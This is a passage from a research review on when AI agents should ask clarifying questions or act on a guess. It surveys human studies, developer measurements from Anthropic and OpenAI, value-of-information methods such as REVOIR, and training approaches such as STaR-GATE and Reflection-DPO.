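In both studies, the simulated user answered promptly and correctly and never lost patience. The condensed bug reports were also vaguer than most real ones, which usually include some code or an error message. Asking questions would probably help real users less than it helped in these studies.

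### How people handle the same doubt

Agents seem to ask too few clarifying questions compared with a perfect detector of vague requests, but how they compare with people is less clear. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied about 100 conversations in which two people built a structure in the block-building game Minecraft. The architect, who could see the target structure, gave instructions, and the builder placed the blocks.

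The builders and architects asked 182 clarification questions and 218 confirmation questions, about four per conversation. But at most one of these questions asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to. Builders who heard "the previous one" or "the same thing on the other side" usually picked a meaning and placed blocks. They often then asked "like this?", which invited a correction and signalled that they were ready for the next instruction.

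Language models given the same conversations were more likely than the human builders to ask about the ambiguous phrase. One model asked whether "the same thing on the other side" meant a mirror image across a particular plane. The human builder in that conversation had started building without asking and then had to make extensive changes. The models asked less often than people about the task as a whole, and they never asked "like this?". They also did not interrupt with questions such as "Are we repeating the structure?", which saved some builders a series of instructions. Models that reasoned step by step before replying asked more questions, and more relevant ones.

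Acting and then checking suits Minecraft because the architect can see a mistake at once and loses little if the builder has to remove a few blocks. People in other jobs may behave differently. An assistant given a vague instruction to wire money would presumably check before sending it.

### What developers measure and recommend

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. In 500,000 sessions, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

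The coding agents in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiments behaved very differently, asking almost no questions. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and product design matters too, since Claude Code has a mode in which it plans the work with the user before starting. The two results also measure different things. A comparison with interruptions doesn't show how many vague requests Claude Code acted on without asking, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

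An agent may stop for reasons other than a vague request. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to ask for passwords or access, and 11% to seek approval before acting. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), so in many cases the agent either should have asked before going ahead or had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

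New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in. It recommends training models to recognize their own uncertainty, and it advises against rules that require a person to approve every action.

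The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a set of instructions for its models, tells a model that is unsure of the user's intent to give an answer that works under several readings, or a safe guess, "stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate". The model should assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. When acting as an agent, it should lean towards caution and minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI likewise expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

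For longer tasks, the agent and the user should first agree on a scope, which covers what the agent may do, how much money or time it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user tells the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. The assistant replies with a summary and one request for approval. The summary repeats the dates and hotel area, and adds non-stop flights, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, none of which the user mentioned.

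This is an explicit confirmation of many details at once, which worked badly in the Dutch train-timetable system because "no" did not show which detail was wrong. In text, the user can reply "make it $3,000" and the agent will read the correction accurately. Confirming the details together therefore keeps most of its speed advantage without the difficulty of recovering from a "no".

OpenAI also gives a reason to limit questions. If an agent asks users to approve trivial actions, they may get into the habit of approving everything without reading it, and the confirmations would then no longer catch errors. The document describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully follow it.

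### Asking first or taking corrections

Supporters of acting first can point to the Minecraft builders and to Claude Code's experienced users, who both chose to correct work in progress. Showing a user a draft may also get a better answer than asking a question. Someone who cannot say how long a summary should be can usually say whether the one on the screen is too long. Most of what agents do also seems easy to reverse. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

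Even if only a small share of actions are irreversible, they can affect many tasks. If they were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would take at least one irreversible action 55% of the time. They are certainly not spread evenly, but an average over single actions doesn't show how many tasks contain one. Also, nearly half the sampled actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version.

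The case for asking first rests partly on the drop in success when details are missing. But neither Vijayvargiya and colleagues nor Pu and colleagues tested the alternative that Claude Code's users prefer, which is to let the agent act and then correct it. In their experiments, an agent that could not ask also received no corrections, so it had one chance to guess right. The results show that agents need the missing information, but not whether they need it before acting. A fair test would let the user respond to the first attempt, then count the effort on both sides.

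Corrections also depend on the user noticing the mistake. With older spoken systems, Hirschman and Pao's users caught most misunderstandings, while Skantze's let most wrong guesses pass. An agent's wrong assumption may be in one file out of thirty, or in a figure halfway down a report. Programmers can run tests, but as Anthropic points out, checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. The mistake is easier to find if the agent states its assumption and the user reads it before relying on the result.

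The timing of a question also matters, because a misreading early in a long task can spoil all the work built on it, and the user may not look until the end. A question about the goal is therefore more useful early on, when the answer can save the most work. A question about a detail may be better left until the agent has looked for the answer itself, as the Sonnet models did with the code.

An agent can also make its mistakes easier to undo, which the telephone systems could hardly do. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI recommends that the assistant propose archiving the emails instead of deleting them, and showing the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. If the agent archives the wrong email, the user can get it back. An agent can also save an email as a draft, work on a copy of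 a file, or try a command in a mode that changes nothing, and so wait to ask the user until it reaches a step that nobody can undo.

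## Can an agent calculate whether a question is worth asking?

The voicemail system could calculate what a question was worth because Williams and Young had supplied all the numbers. Nobody can supply them in advance for a request like "Write the summary". Since 2025, several groups have let a language model estimate them during the conversation. The model estimates what the user might mean, how the user would answer a question and how good the resulting work would be, and ordinary code uses these estimates to compare asking with acting.

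*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a program of this kind. It treats the conversation as a POMDP and looks one question ahead.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn did in the 1947 film, Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake and Sebastian Cabot in a 1973 television film.

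REVOIR first has the model propose up to five interpretations of the request, each of which must lead to a different answer. The model scores each interpretation from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR scales the scores to add up to 1. It uses these weights as the belief state instead of applying Bayes' rule, which would require the probability that a user with a given intent would type exactly these words. A language model can estimate this probability, but typos and the length of the text distort it.

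Suppose the weights are 0.7 for the 1947 film, 0.2 for the remake and 0.1 for the television film (these numbers are invented). The model writes an answer, "Edmund Gwenn", and scores it against each reading. If the answer scores 1 for the 1947 film and 0 for the others, answering now has an expected score of 0.7.

The model then writes five candidate questions. For each question and each reading, it writes the reply a user with that reading would give, so five readings produce 25 simulated replies. After each reply, the program reweights the readings, and the model writes and scores a new answer. "Which version do you mean?" separates all three films, so the answer that follows is always right and asking is worth 1, minus a penalty for the question and the reply. REVOIR checks whether that is more than 0.7.

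Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call the 1 in this example the "value of information". The usual definition subtracts the value of acting now, which is 0.7, so the question is worth 0.3. Both definitions lead to the same decision, because $1 - c > 0.7$ exactly when $0.3 > c$, where $c$ is the penalty for asking.

Information can't have a negative value if the agent picks the best act after each answer. But REVOIR wrote only one answer at a time in its question-answering tests, to save computing, and a single draft may be poor. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and each draft comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible answer with probability at least $1-\delta$. Asking is then certain to help, before its price, if a perfect writer would gain more than

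$$\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^K$$

from the reply, where $K$ is the number of drafts. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the gain has to exceed 0.24 with one draft and about 0.05 with five.

The penalty for a message is zero up to a set number of words, then rises steadily with length, reaching 1 at twice that number. In the main runs, the threshold was 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user, so a 120-word question from the agent had a penalty of 0.2, and "Which version do you mean?" had none. When REVOIR did not ask a short question, it was usually because the model predicted that asking would not lead to a better answer.

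### Breakfast for a simulated user

The first of two experiments used ADAPT, a text-based simulation of a kitchen with more than 230 objects. The agent makes a breakfast, such as an omelette, for a user whose preferences it can't see, like non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The score is the percentage of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. There were 16 users and eight breakfasts, and in each of four rounds the researchers held back four users as "unseen".

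Every method ran on Llama 3.1 70B. REVOIR asked all its questions before it started cooking. To estimate a question's value, the model wrote a cooking plan, predicted the state of the kitchen at the end and judged which preferences that state would satisfy.

| Method | Seen users: preferences satisfied | Questions | Unseen users: preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 0 | 28.6% | 0 |
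| Reasons step by step, asks if it chooses | 36.1% | 2.3 | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 9.8 | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 22.2 | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 2.0 | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 2.1 | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Has the user's preferences in its prompt | 65.5% | 0 | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR beat the fine-tuned policy (the next section covers its training) by 13 to 15 points and asked about a fifth as many questions. The examples were the true preference lists of the 12 seen users. When REVOIR served one of those 12, the examples included that user's own list, so 56.0% is the fairer figure.

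How REVOIR stored its beliefs mattered at least as much as the calculation. The version in the table gave each of 16 possible preferences its own probability. Another version kept six complete preference lists, each with a weight. It compared asking with acting in the same way, but its guesses about the user were worse. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences with about the same number of questions, no better than the agent that reasoned step by step.

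The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, or a twentieth of a percentage point. REVOIR still stopped after about two questions, although an agent given all the preferences scored several points higher. Either REVOIR underestimated the value of some questions, or further answers would not have improved the cooking. The agent that always asked gives some support to the second explanation, since its 20 extra questions raised its score only slightly above that of REVOIR without examples.

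### Fewer questions, similar answers

The second experiment used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions with a reference answer for each possible meaning. GPT-4o-mini played the user, who had one meaning in mind, and also graded the final answer from 0 to 1. An agent could ask up to ten questions. In one version, the first answer ended the conversation. In the other, if the agent answered for the wrong meaning, the user could send up to five corrections, each pointing towards the intended meaning without revealing the answer.

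The most detailed results are for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The larger budget below allowed the agent 400 words per message and the user 200.

| Method | No corrections: questions | Score | With corrections: questions | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons step by step | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Asks until confident | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| Information gain | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
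| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| Information gain, larger budget | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, larger budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.562 |

Answering immediately scored 0.495, and a model that reworded the right answer from its prompt scored 0.619. Clarification therefore had little room to help, and the methods differed by only a few hundredths. REVOIR with no corrections and the smaller budget closed about a third of the gap between 0.495 and 0.619. The ordinary reasoning agent scored slightly higher but asked twice as many questions, so REVOIR's main benefit with this model was asking fewer questions. REVOIR used about 10,600 tokens (word fragments) per conversation, four times as many as the reasoning agent.

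With two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also gave better answers than every version of the reasoning agent when there were no corrections. The two methods that aimed at certainty scored about as well as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran the reasoning agent on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked for very few clarifications, and its scores rose only slightly and unevenly. The researchers think the extra reasoning went into composing the answer. *DelegationBench* (2026) may describe a related gap. It has 156 scenarios in which an agent should sometimes check with the user first, and every model stopped to ask less often when it was acting than when it was judging a proposed action. REVOIR avoids that gap because code makes the choice from the model's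 numbers.

Some reasoning models did well without asking anything. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned at more than the minimum level, its direct answers beat all the methods that asked questions. Asked about Santa, for example, it listed the actors from four versions. The grader didn't penalize length, so a list that included the intended film scored well. Such a list is often a sensible reply to a factual question, and it is close to OpenAI's advice to give an answer that works under several readings. This approach doesn't work when an agent has to act on one reading, such as when it books a flight.

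### Answer first, then take corrections

Unlike the experiments of Vijayvargiya and colleagues and of Pu and colleagues, the second version of the question-answering test lets the user respond to a first attempt. REVOIR plans for this by adding the value of a possible correction to the value of answering now:

$$V_{\text{act}} \approx R_{\text{now}} + (1 - w_{\max})\,(R_{\text{after}} - C)$$

Here $R_{\text{now}}$ is the expected reward of the first answer, $R_{\text{after}}$ is the expected reward of a second answer after a correction, and $C$ is the penalty for the correction. The user will need to correct the answer with probability $1 - w_{\max}$, where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight on any reading.

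For the Santa question, this gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 1, the same as the value of asking. REVOIR asks only if asking is worth more, so it answers "Edmund Gwenn" and relies on the user to correct it if that's wrong. The formula can also overestimate the value of acting. If "Edmund Gwenn" earned 0.2 on each of the other two readings, the formula would count both that partial credit and the correction, giving 1.06, which is more than a perfect answer can earn.

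REVOIR asked fewer questions at every budget when users could correct it. At the smallest budget, questions fell from 1.94 to 1.00, but users made 1.25 corrections, so the total of questions and corrections rose slightly. That total fell at the six larger budgets, from 5.57 to 3.85 at the largest. The ordinary reasoning agent and the agent that asked until it was confident both asked more questions when users could correct them. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, practically stopped asking under almost every method.

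Scores rose for nearly every method when users could correct the answer, which is some evidence for acting first. But the study did not test an agent that relied on corrections alone, so its results don't show how many of the remaining questions were useful. The effort measure also counts a question and a correction equally, although a user must read an answer and see that it is wrong before correcting it.

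The simulated user checked every answer against its exact intent, but real users may miss a mistake. If they let a share $u$ of wrong answers pass, the expected value of answering immediately in the Santa example is only 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − $u$). With Skantze's estimate of 82% for short implicit confirmations, that value is 0.75, so REVOIR should ask unless the penalty for asking is above 0.25. If users catch 85% of errors, as Hirschman and Pao's did, the value is 0.955, and answering first is better even when the penalty is only 0.05.

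A wrong answer about a film also does no harm before it is corrected. REVOIR's framework allows a penalty for wrong actions, but this experiment penalized only long messages. An agent about to send an email would need that penalty, and often no correction would come in time.

### Why chasing certainty takes more questions

The "information gain" agent in the table is REVOIR, except that its reward for acting is how concentrated its beliefs are. It therefore values an answer for narrowing down the readings, whether or not the reply to the user improves. This is a special case of the same calculation, because a question's value equals its information gain when the reward is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to the true reading.

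With Llama 3.1 8B and no corrections, this agent went from about two questions to nine as its word budget grew, while its score stayed below 0.54. It kept asking because another question could still sharpen its beliefs. Zhang and colleagues had made the same complaint about the robot Flo. However, when users could correct it, the information-gain agent reached the highest score of any method, 0.577, with a middling budget and seven clarifications per conversation. If users don't mind questions, an agent loses little by asking them to reduce its uncertainty.

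The agent that asks until it is confident assigns no penalty to questions. It stops when its beliefs have moved a set fraction of the way from complete uncertainty to certainty, and scores from 0 to 10 make that hard to reach. Suppose one reading fits the conversation perfectly and scores 10, while the other four score a neutral 5 because the conversation gives no evidence about them. If the weights are the scores divided by their total, the first reading gets 0.33 and each of the others 0.17, which is only 3% of the way to certainty. Even if the other four score 1 each, the figure is 38%, still well below the 65% threshold for Llama 3.1 8B without corrections.

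The researchers had to tune that threshold separately for each model, with and without corrections, and the best values ran from 25% to 85%.

### More information, hardly better shots

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) tests information gain in a game with exact rules, a version of Battleship in which a Captain looks for ships hidden on an 8-by-8 board. On each turn the Captain either fires at a square or asks a yes/no question of a Spotter, who sees the whole board. The Captain can ask up to 15 questions and fire up to 40 shots. Forty-two people played 126 games, and language models then played on the same boards.

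The belief state is a large sample of boards that fit everything known so far. The model writes the questions and translates each one into a short program. Running the program on every sampled board shows how often the answer would be yes, so the model doesn't have to estimate how likely each answer is. The most informative question splits the boards in half, but it gives 0.53 bits instead of a full bit because the calculation assumes that the Spotter is wrong 10% of the time.

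The agent picks the question with the highest information gain, but it uses a different test to decide whether to ask it. It compares the chance of a hit with its best shot now to the expected chance with its best shot after the answer, and asks if the second figure, multiplied by 0.95, is larger than the first. If the best shot now has a 50% chance, a question has to raise the expected chance above 52.6%. The 0.95 acts as a penalty for asking, since questions within the limit otherwise carry none.

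| Model | Playing unaided | With calculated questions, shots and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.367 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | not tested |

The scores combine the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares hit, and a perfect score is 1. With all three calculations, both weaker models beat people on the same boards in more than 80% of comparisons. On its own, choosing questions by information gain raised what the models learned by up to 0.227 bits per question and almost eliminated questions whose answers they already knew (18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's questions before, 0.2% after). But the two weaker models still fired at the wrong squares despite the extra information, and their scores rose by only 0.021 to 0.026. Grand and colleagues got a more reliable gain by calculating the best shot from the sampled boards.

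In this game, even task-relevant information is worth little to an agent that can't act on it. This may also be why the coding agent Qwen gained nothing from asking which files to change.

Timing also mattered. Without help, the weaker models asked nearly all 15 questions at the start. People and GPT-5 asked about eight, several early on and some later, after the first shots had shown what was still unclear. The test for whether to ask moved the weaker models towards that pattern. Grand and colleagues found similar gains in the guessing game "Guess Who?", where GPT-4o's success rate rose from 62% to 90% and Llama 4 Scout's from 30% to 72%.

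### When a mistake matters more

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a question's value. The agent asks the highest-value question if that value exceeds a fixed threshold. The language model gives a probability to each item on a known list, such as 15 diseases, and estimates those probabilities again after each simulated answer. Questions must be yes/no or multiple choice so that the program can go through every possible reply.

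They tried the method in four domains with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- Guessing an animal from a list of 100, for a reward of 1.
- Diagnosing one of 15 conditions, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10.
- Choosing the flight a user would prefer out of three, after seeing five of the user's earlier choices.
- Buying a product in a simulated shop after the researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the request.

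Dialogues from two games show how rewards affect when an agent stops asking. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05, and the comparison method stopped once the model was 90% confident. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident in "alpaca", because another question was worth no more than the penalty. The comparison method asked 17 questions and gave the same, correct answer. In the medical game, the comparison method reached 90% confidence after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent calculated that another question was still worth 0.70, so it continued through the 13th question and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

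Dong and colleagues report their largest gain, 1.36 points, in a comparison at five prices in which Gemini played the animal and medical games together. The scores appear to be totals out of 20 for ten animal games and one diagnosis.

| Price per question | Value-of-information agent | Best other method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | +0.84 |
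| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.96 |

The researchers tried nine settings of the other methods at each penalty for asking, so the first three rows are a fair success for a method with no threshold to tune. But the fuller results in the same paper give different figures for the same model, games and penalty of 0.05. There the agent scores 4.05, only 0.26 more than the 3.79 scored by a model simply told to ask when necessary.

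The last row is more worrying because the agent asked questions at a price of 0.20, when the best policy was never to ask, and ended below zero. An agent with accurate estimates would not lose by asking, on average, since it asks only when the expected gain is greater than the price. This agent's estimates must therefore have been too optimistic. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

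The other two domains produced smaller differences. At a price of 0.05:

| | GPT-4.1: this method | GPT-4.1: best other method | Gemini: this method | Gemini: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Online shop | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

In the shop, GPT-4.1 did best by buying immediately. Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but a large share of those were matches.

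The researchers call the method "parameter-free", and it does have no thresholds to set. But someone still has to decide that a diagnosis is worth ten times as much as identifying an animal, and that each question carries a penalty of 0.05, whether it is the first or the twentieth. They acknowledge this and describe the fixed penalty as a first approximation. A wrong diagnosis also only forfeits the reward, whereas in a clinic it could do harm, so a doctor would want to keep asking for longer.

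None of these calculations assigns any value to obtaining permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses a similar one-step comparison of value and burden, but it also keeps a record that is updated when an answer contains verified permission. With such a record, an agent that is certain which invoice to pay would still have a reason to ask for permission to pay it.

### Looking one question ahead

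REVOIR, the method of Dong and colleagues, and that of Grand and colleagues all use one-step look-ahead, the last with a discount of 5%. This rule failed in the voicemail problem because one unreliable answer was too weak to change the decision. Typed answers are much more reliable, so a single answer will more often be enough. The rule can still fail when the user has left out two details and the agent needs both.

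Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for booking a ticket with the right city and date and 0 otherwise, and there are two equally likely options for each. Its expected reward is 0.25 if it books now, 0.5 after one question and 1 after two. If each question carries a penalty of 0.3, an agent that looks only one question ahead books immediately, because the first question adds only 0.25. Asking both questions would have given it 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is more than the 0.25 it gets by booking now.

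The medical dialogue shows the same kind of jump. The agent estimated the value of its first three questions at 0.6, 0.34 and 2.15. If it had asked only questions worth more than 0.5, it would have stopped after the first and never reached the third.

GPT-4.1's flight results also suggest that it stopped asking questions too early. When the true penalty per question was 0.05, the agent that planned with that penalty asked 0.82 questions on average and scored 0.25, while an agent that planned with a penalty of 0.01 asked 1.49 and scored 0.28. Gemini did not show this effect, so it may be specific to GPT-4.1's estimates.

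An agent can plan further ahead if the problem is simple enough. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that is stuck on a task and can either search for what it needs or send a question to a person who may be busy. The best policy over the whole task depends only on the number of failed searches, much as the tiger problem required only a count of sounds. The agent asks when that number reaches a threshold, and may keep searching while it waits. In one worked case, it asks immediately if the fee for a question is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the fee is 3, after three if it is 8 and after six if it is 60. Calculating the threshold requires knowing the chance that each further search will succeed, which an agent looking through an unfamiliar code base would have to guess.

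### Checking the model's guesses

REVOIR uses one language model to propose the intents, play the user, write the answer and score it, so the model can make the same mistake in several of these steps. If none of the five proposed intents is what the user meant, no simulated user will say so. The household test was easier than real use would be, because the same model played the actual user and predicted the user's replies, with nearly identical instructions for both.

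The question-answering test used separate models for the two roles. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried a user who dismissed 20% of clarifications with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's planning did not account for. REVOIR still gave the best answers with both Llama models when there were no corrections.

People have checked only the simulated user's verdicts and the automatic grades. Nine members of a university read logged conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. They would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, so real users might send fewer corrections than the simulated one did. They also compared pairs of answers to the same question and saw no difference in quality in 39 of 96 pairs. In the other 57, their preference matched the automatic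 grade 41 times. This agreement is reasonable, but readers may not notice score differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods.

Researchers can check these estimates on tasks where the true value of a question is known. *Ask2Decide*, the benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), turns a decision into an optimization problem and withholds some of the facts. A person acting as the operator has those facts and answers only questions about a specific object. A solver calculates exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision, a quantity called regret, and how good the agent's final plan is given all the facts. No experiment with REVOIR has compared a model's estimates of a question's value with exact values like these.

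*Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses regret to model when people ask and when they act. Their expected regret is how much they expect to lose by acting on what they know, which equals what Howard's clairvoyant would be worth to them. Such a model could help set the penalty for asking a question from people's behaviour, but in REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues, a designer still sets it.

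## Can a model be trained to ask at the right moments?

REVOIR calculates the value of a question in every conversation, and in one test this took four times as many tokens as ordinary reasoning. A model could instead learn from many practice conversations which questions are useful, and then ask them without calculating their value. However, the usual way of training assistants may teach them to avoid questions.

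### Why a question rates badly on its own

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several candidates for the next reply in a conversation and training makes the kind of reply they prefer more likely. The raters don't see how the conversation would have continued after each candidate.

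Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, and 100 raters are split evenly between them. One candidate reply answers for the first meaning, and the other asks which meaning the user intended. The first reply gives 50 raters the answer they wanted, but the second doesn't give anyone an answer yet. If the raters could reply to the question and read what followed, all 100 might get the right answer. Rating only the immediate reply repeats the mistake of the greedy manager in the ticket problem, which counted only the reward for the current turn and so issued a ticket with even odds of being right.

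*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests this as a likely reason why models presume one meaning, but calls it speculation. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that found a correlation between more of this training and fewer follow-up questions from models.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplies code, which is wrong and includes unrequested steps such as removing common words. The other asks about the user's preferences. A language model that rated each reply for helpfulness preferred the wrong code. A test of whether the code worked gave both replies zero, because the first reply's code was wrong and the second contained none. When the researchers simulated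 the next two or three turns and scored the outcome, the question scored much higher. This is a single example that the researchers chose to illustrate their method.

### Rewarding the answer that follows

Andukuri and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to ask questions that lead to better answers. They used GPT-4 to create profiles of 110 fictional people and to write an ideal answer for each person to everyday requests, such as which wine goes with steak. This gave 25,500 combinations of person and request. For each training combination, Mistral held ten conversations with another model that played the person, without seeing the person's profile. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable, trained Mistral on it and repeated the process. After two rounds, its answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

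Questions carried no penalty. Training on the questions alone made Mistral worse at answering, and the researchers warn that such a model may end up always asking. They prevented this by ending each training conversation with an answer. But they set the length of those conversations to at most three turns, so although Mistral learned what to ask, it had little chance to learn when to stop asking.

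Zhang, Knox and Choi let the model choose between asking and answering. They used Google searches that several people had answered, often differently, and treated each distinct answer as what one simulated user wanted. The model wrote several candidate questions and one direct answer. For each question, the simulated users replied and the model answered them. A candidate's score was the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted. The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred reply in a pair relative to the other.

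The only penalty for asking a question was that ties went to the direct answer. If asking led to the right answer for three users in five and the direct answer was right for two, the model learned to ask, even though all five users had to take an extra turn.

The scores below, for the model Llama 2, compare the system's answers with the ones users expected, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Asked on | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
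|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0% | 25.4 | 16.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitating examples | 100% | 31.0 | 21.6 | 25.9 |
| Always asks, trained on ratings of single replies | 100% | 31.0 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| Always asks, trained on the later answer | 100% | 38.3 | 28.2 | 32.8 |
| Chooses, trained on the later answer | 56% | 28.9 | 21.1 | 24.3 |

Judging a question by the later answer clearly beat judging the question alone. With two other models, rating single replies changed the overall score by less than a point, while judging by the later answer added about five points. But this comparison is about which question to ask, so it does not directly show that single-reply ratings make a model answer when it should ask.

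Asking also raised the scores for clear questions, which should have needed no clarification. The simulated user knew the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. Someone looking up a fact usually can't give such hints, so asking would probably help real users less.

The last row shows that the model learned little about when to ask. It scored 24.3, and asking on a random 56% of questions would have scored 23.4. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. A separate program trained to predict whether a clarifying question was needed matched the labels better, at 59.0%, but led to slightly worse answers. Zhang, Knox and Choi suggest that their model did not ask about some ambiguous questions because it could not have used the reply,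 in which case it was right not to ask.

Wu and colleagues looked further ahead. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on simulated conversations about writing documents, coding and solving maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. To score a reply, they simulated how the conversation might continue and averaged the results of

$$R = \text{task success} + \text{engagement} - \min(\lambda \times \text{length},\, 1)$$

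where a language model rates engagement from 0 to 1, length counts the tokens that the user reads and writes, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. A question therefore costs the user's reading and typing, but it may also earn points for engagement whether or not it helps.

The best version produced working code 13.0% of the time and correct maths answers 16.5% of the time, compared with 11.0% and 12.5% for the same model prompted to ask questions. Its conversations were also shorter. Rewards based on the conversation one to three turns ahead worked better than rewards for the immediate reply, even when both used the same formula.

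### A teacher that never needs to ask

Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) designed the breakfast simulation and, in *ADAPT*, the policy that REVOIR beat there. They started with a teacher, a language model that could see the user's preferences, and a student, the same model without access to them. The teacher never asks questions because it already knows the preferences. A student that copies the teacher adding almonds to cereal will also add them for people who don't want them. A student trained only to copy the teacher asked roughly one question per meal and satisfied 16.5% of new users' preferences, compared with 28.6% for a model that never asked.

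Their method, Reflection-DPO, adds the missing questions in four steps:

1. The student prepares a meal, and at each step the researchers compare its action with the teacher's.
2. If they differ, the student writes a question that might have helped it predict the teacher's action.
3. The program checks whether that question makes the teacher's action more probable for the student.
4. If the gain is large enough, training favours the question over the student's original action. Otherwise, it favours the teacher's action, unless the student finds that action very improbable, in which case the program skips the example.

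The 192 practice meals produced about 5,000 examples, and the preferred action was a question in 37% of them. With the full method, which used DPO, the student satisfied 42.9% of new users' preferences and asked 9.5 questions per meal. When supervised fine-tuning on the same examples replaced DPO, those figures fell to 34.9% and 2.9.

Questions again carried no penalty, and Patel and colleagues report that the student asked more than it needed to. Five or six preferences applied to a typical meal, and the student asked four or five more questions than that. But unlike the untrained models, it asked more questions when more preferences applied.

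Training without a penalty doesn't always make a model ask too many questions. Patel and colleagues also trained a model on the best third of its own attempts, following Andukuri and colleagues, and it asked 2.0 questions per meal. It did no better than the untrained model, which asked 2.3. This method only selects from the model's own attempts, so if nearly all of them contain too few questions, the training examples will too.

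### Copying when people ask

Recorded conversations show people asking about things they don't know, but Madureira and Schlangen (2024) argue in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* that a model cannot learn well when to ask by imitating them. People in a conversation build up a shared understanding and ask when something is unclear to them. A model trained on the transcript is an overhearer, so it has to guess what was unclear to somebody else.

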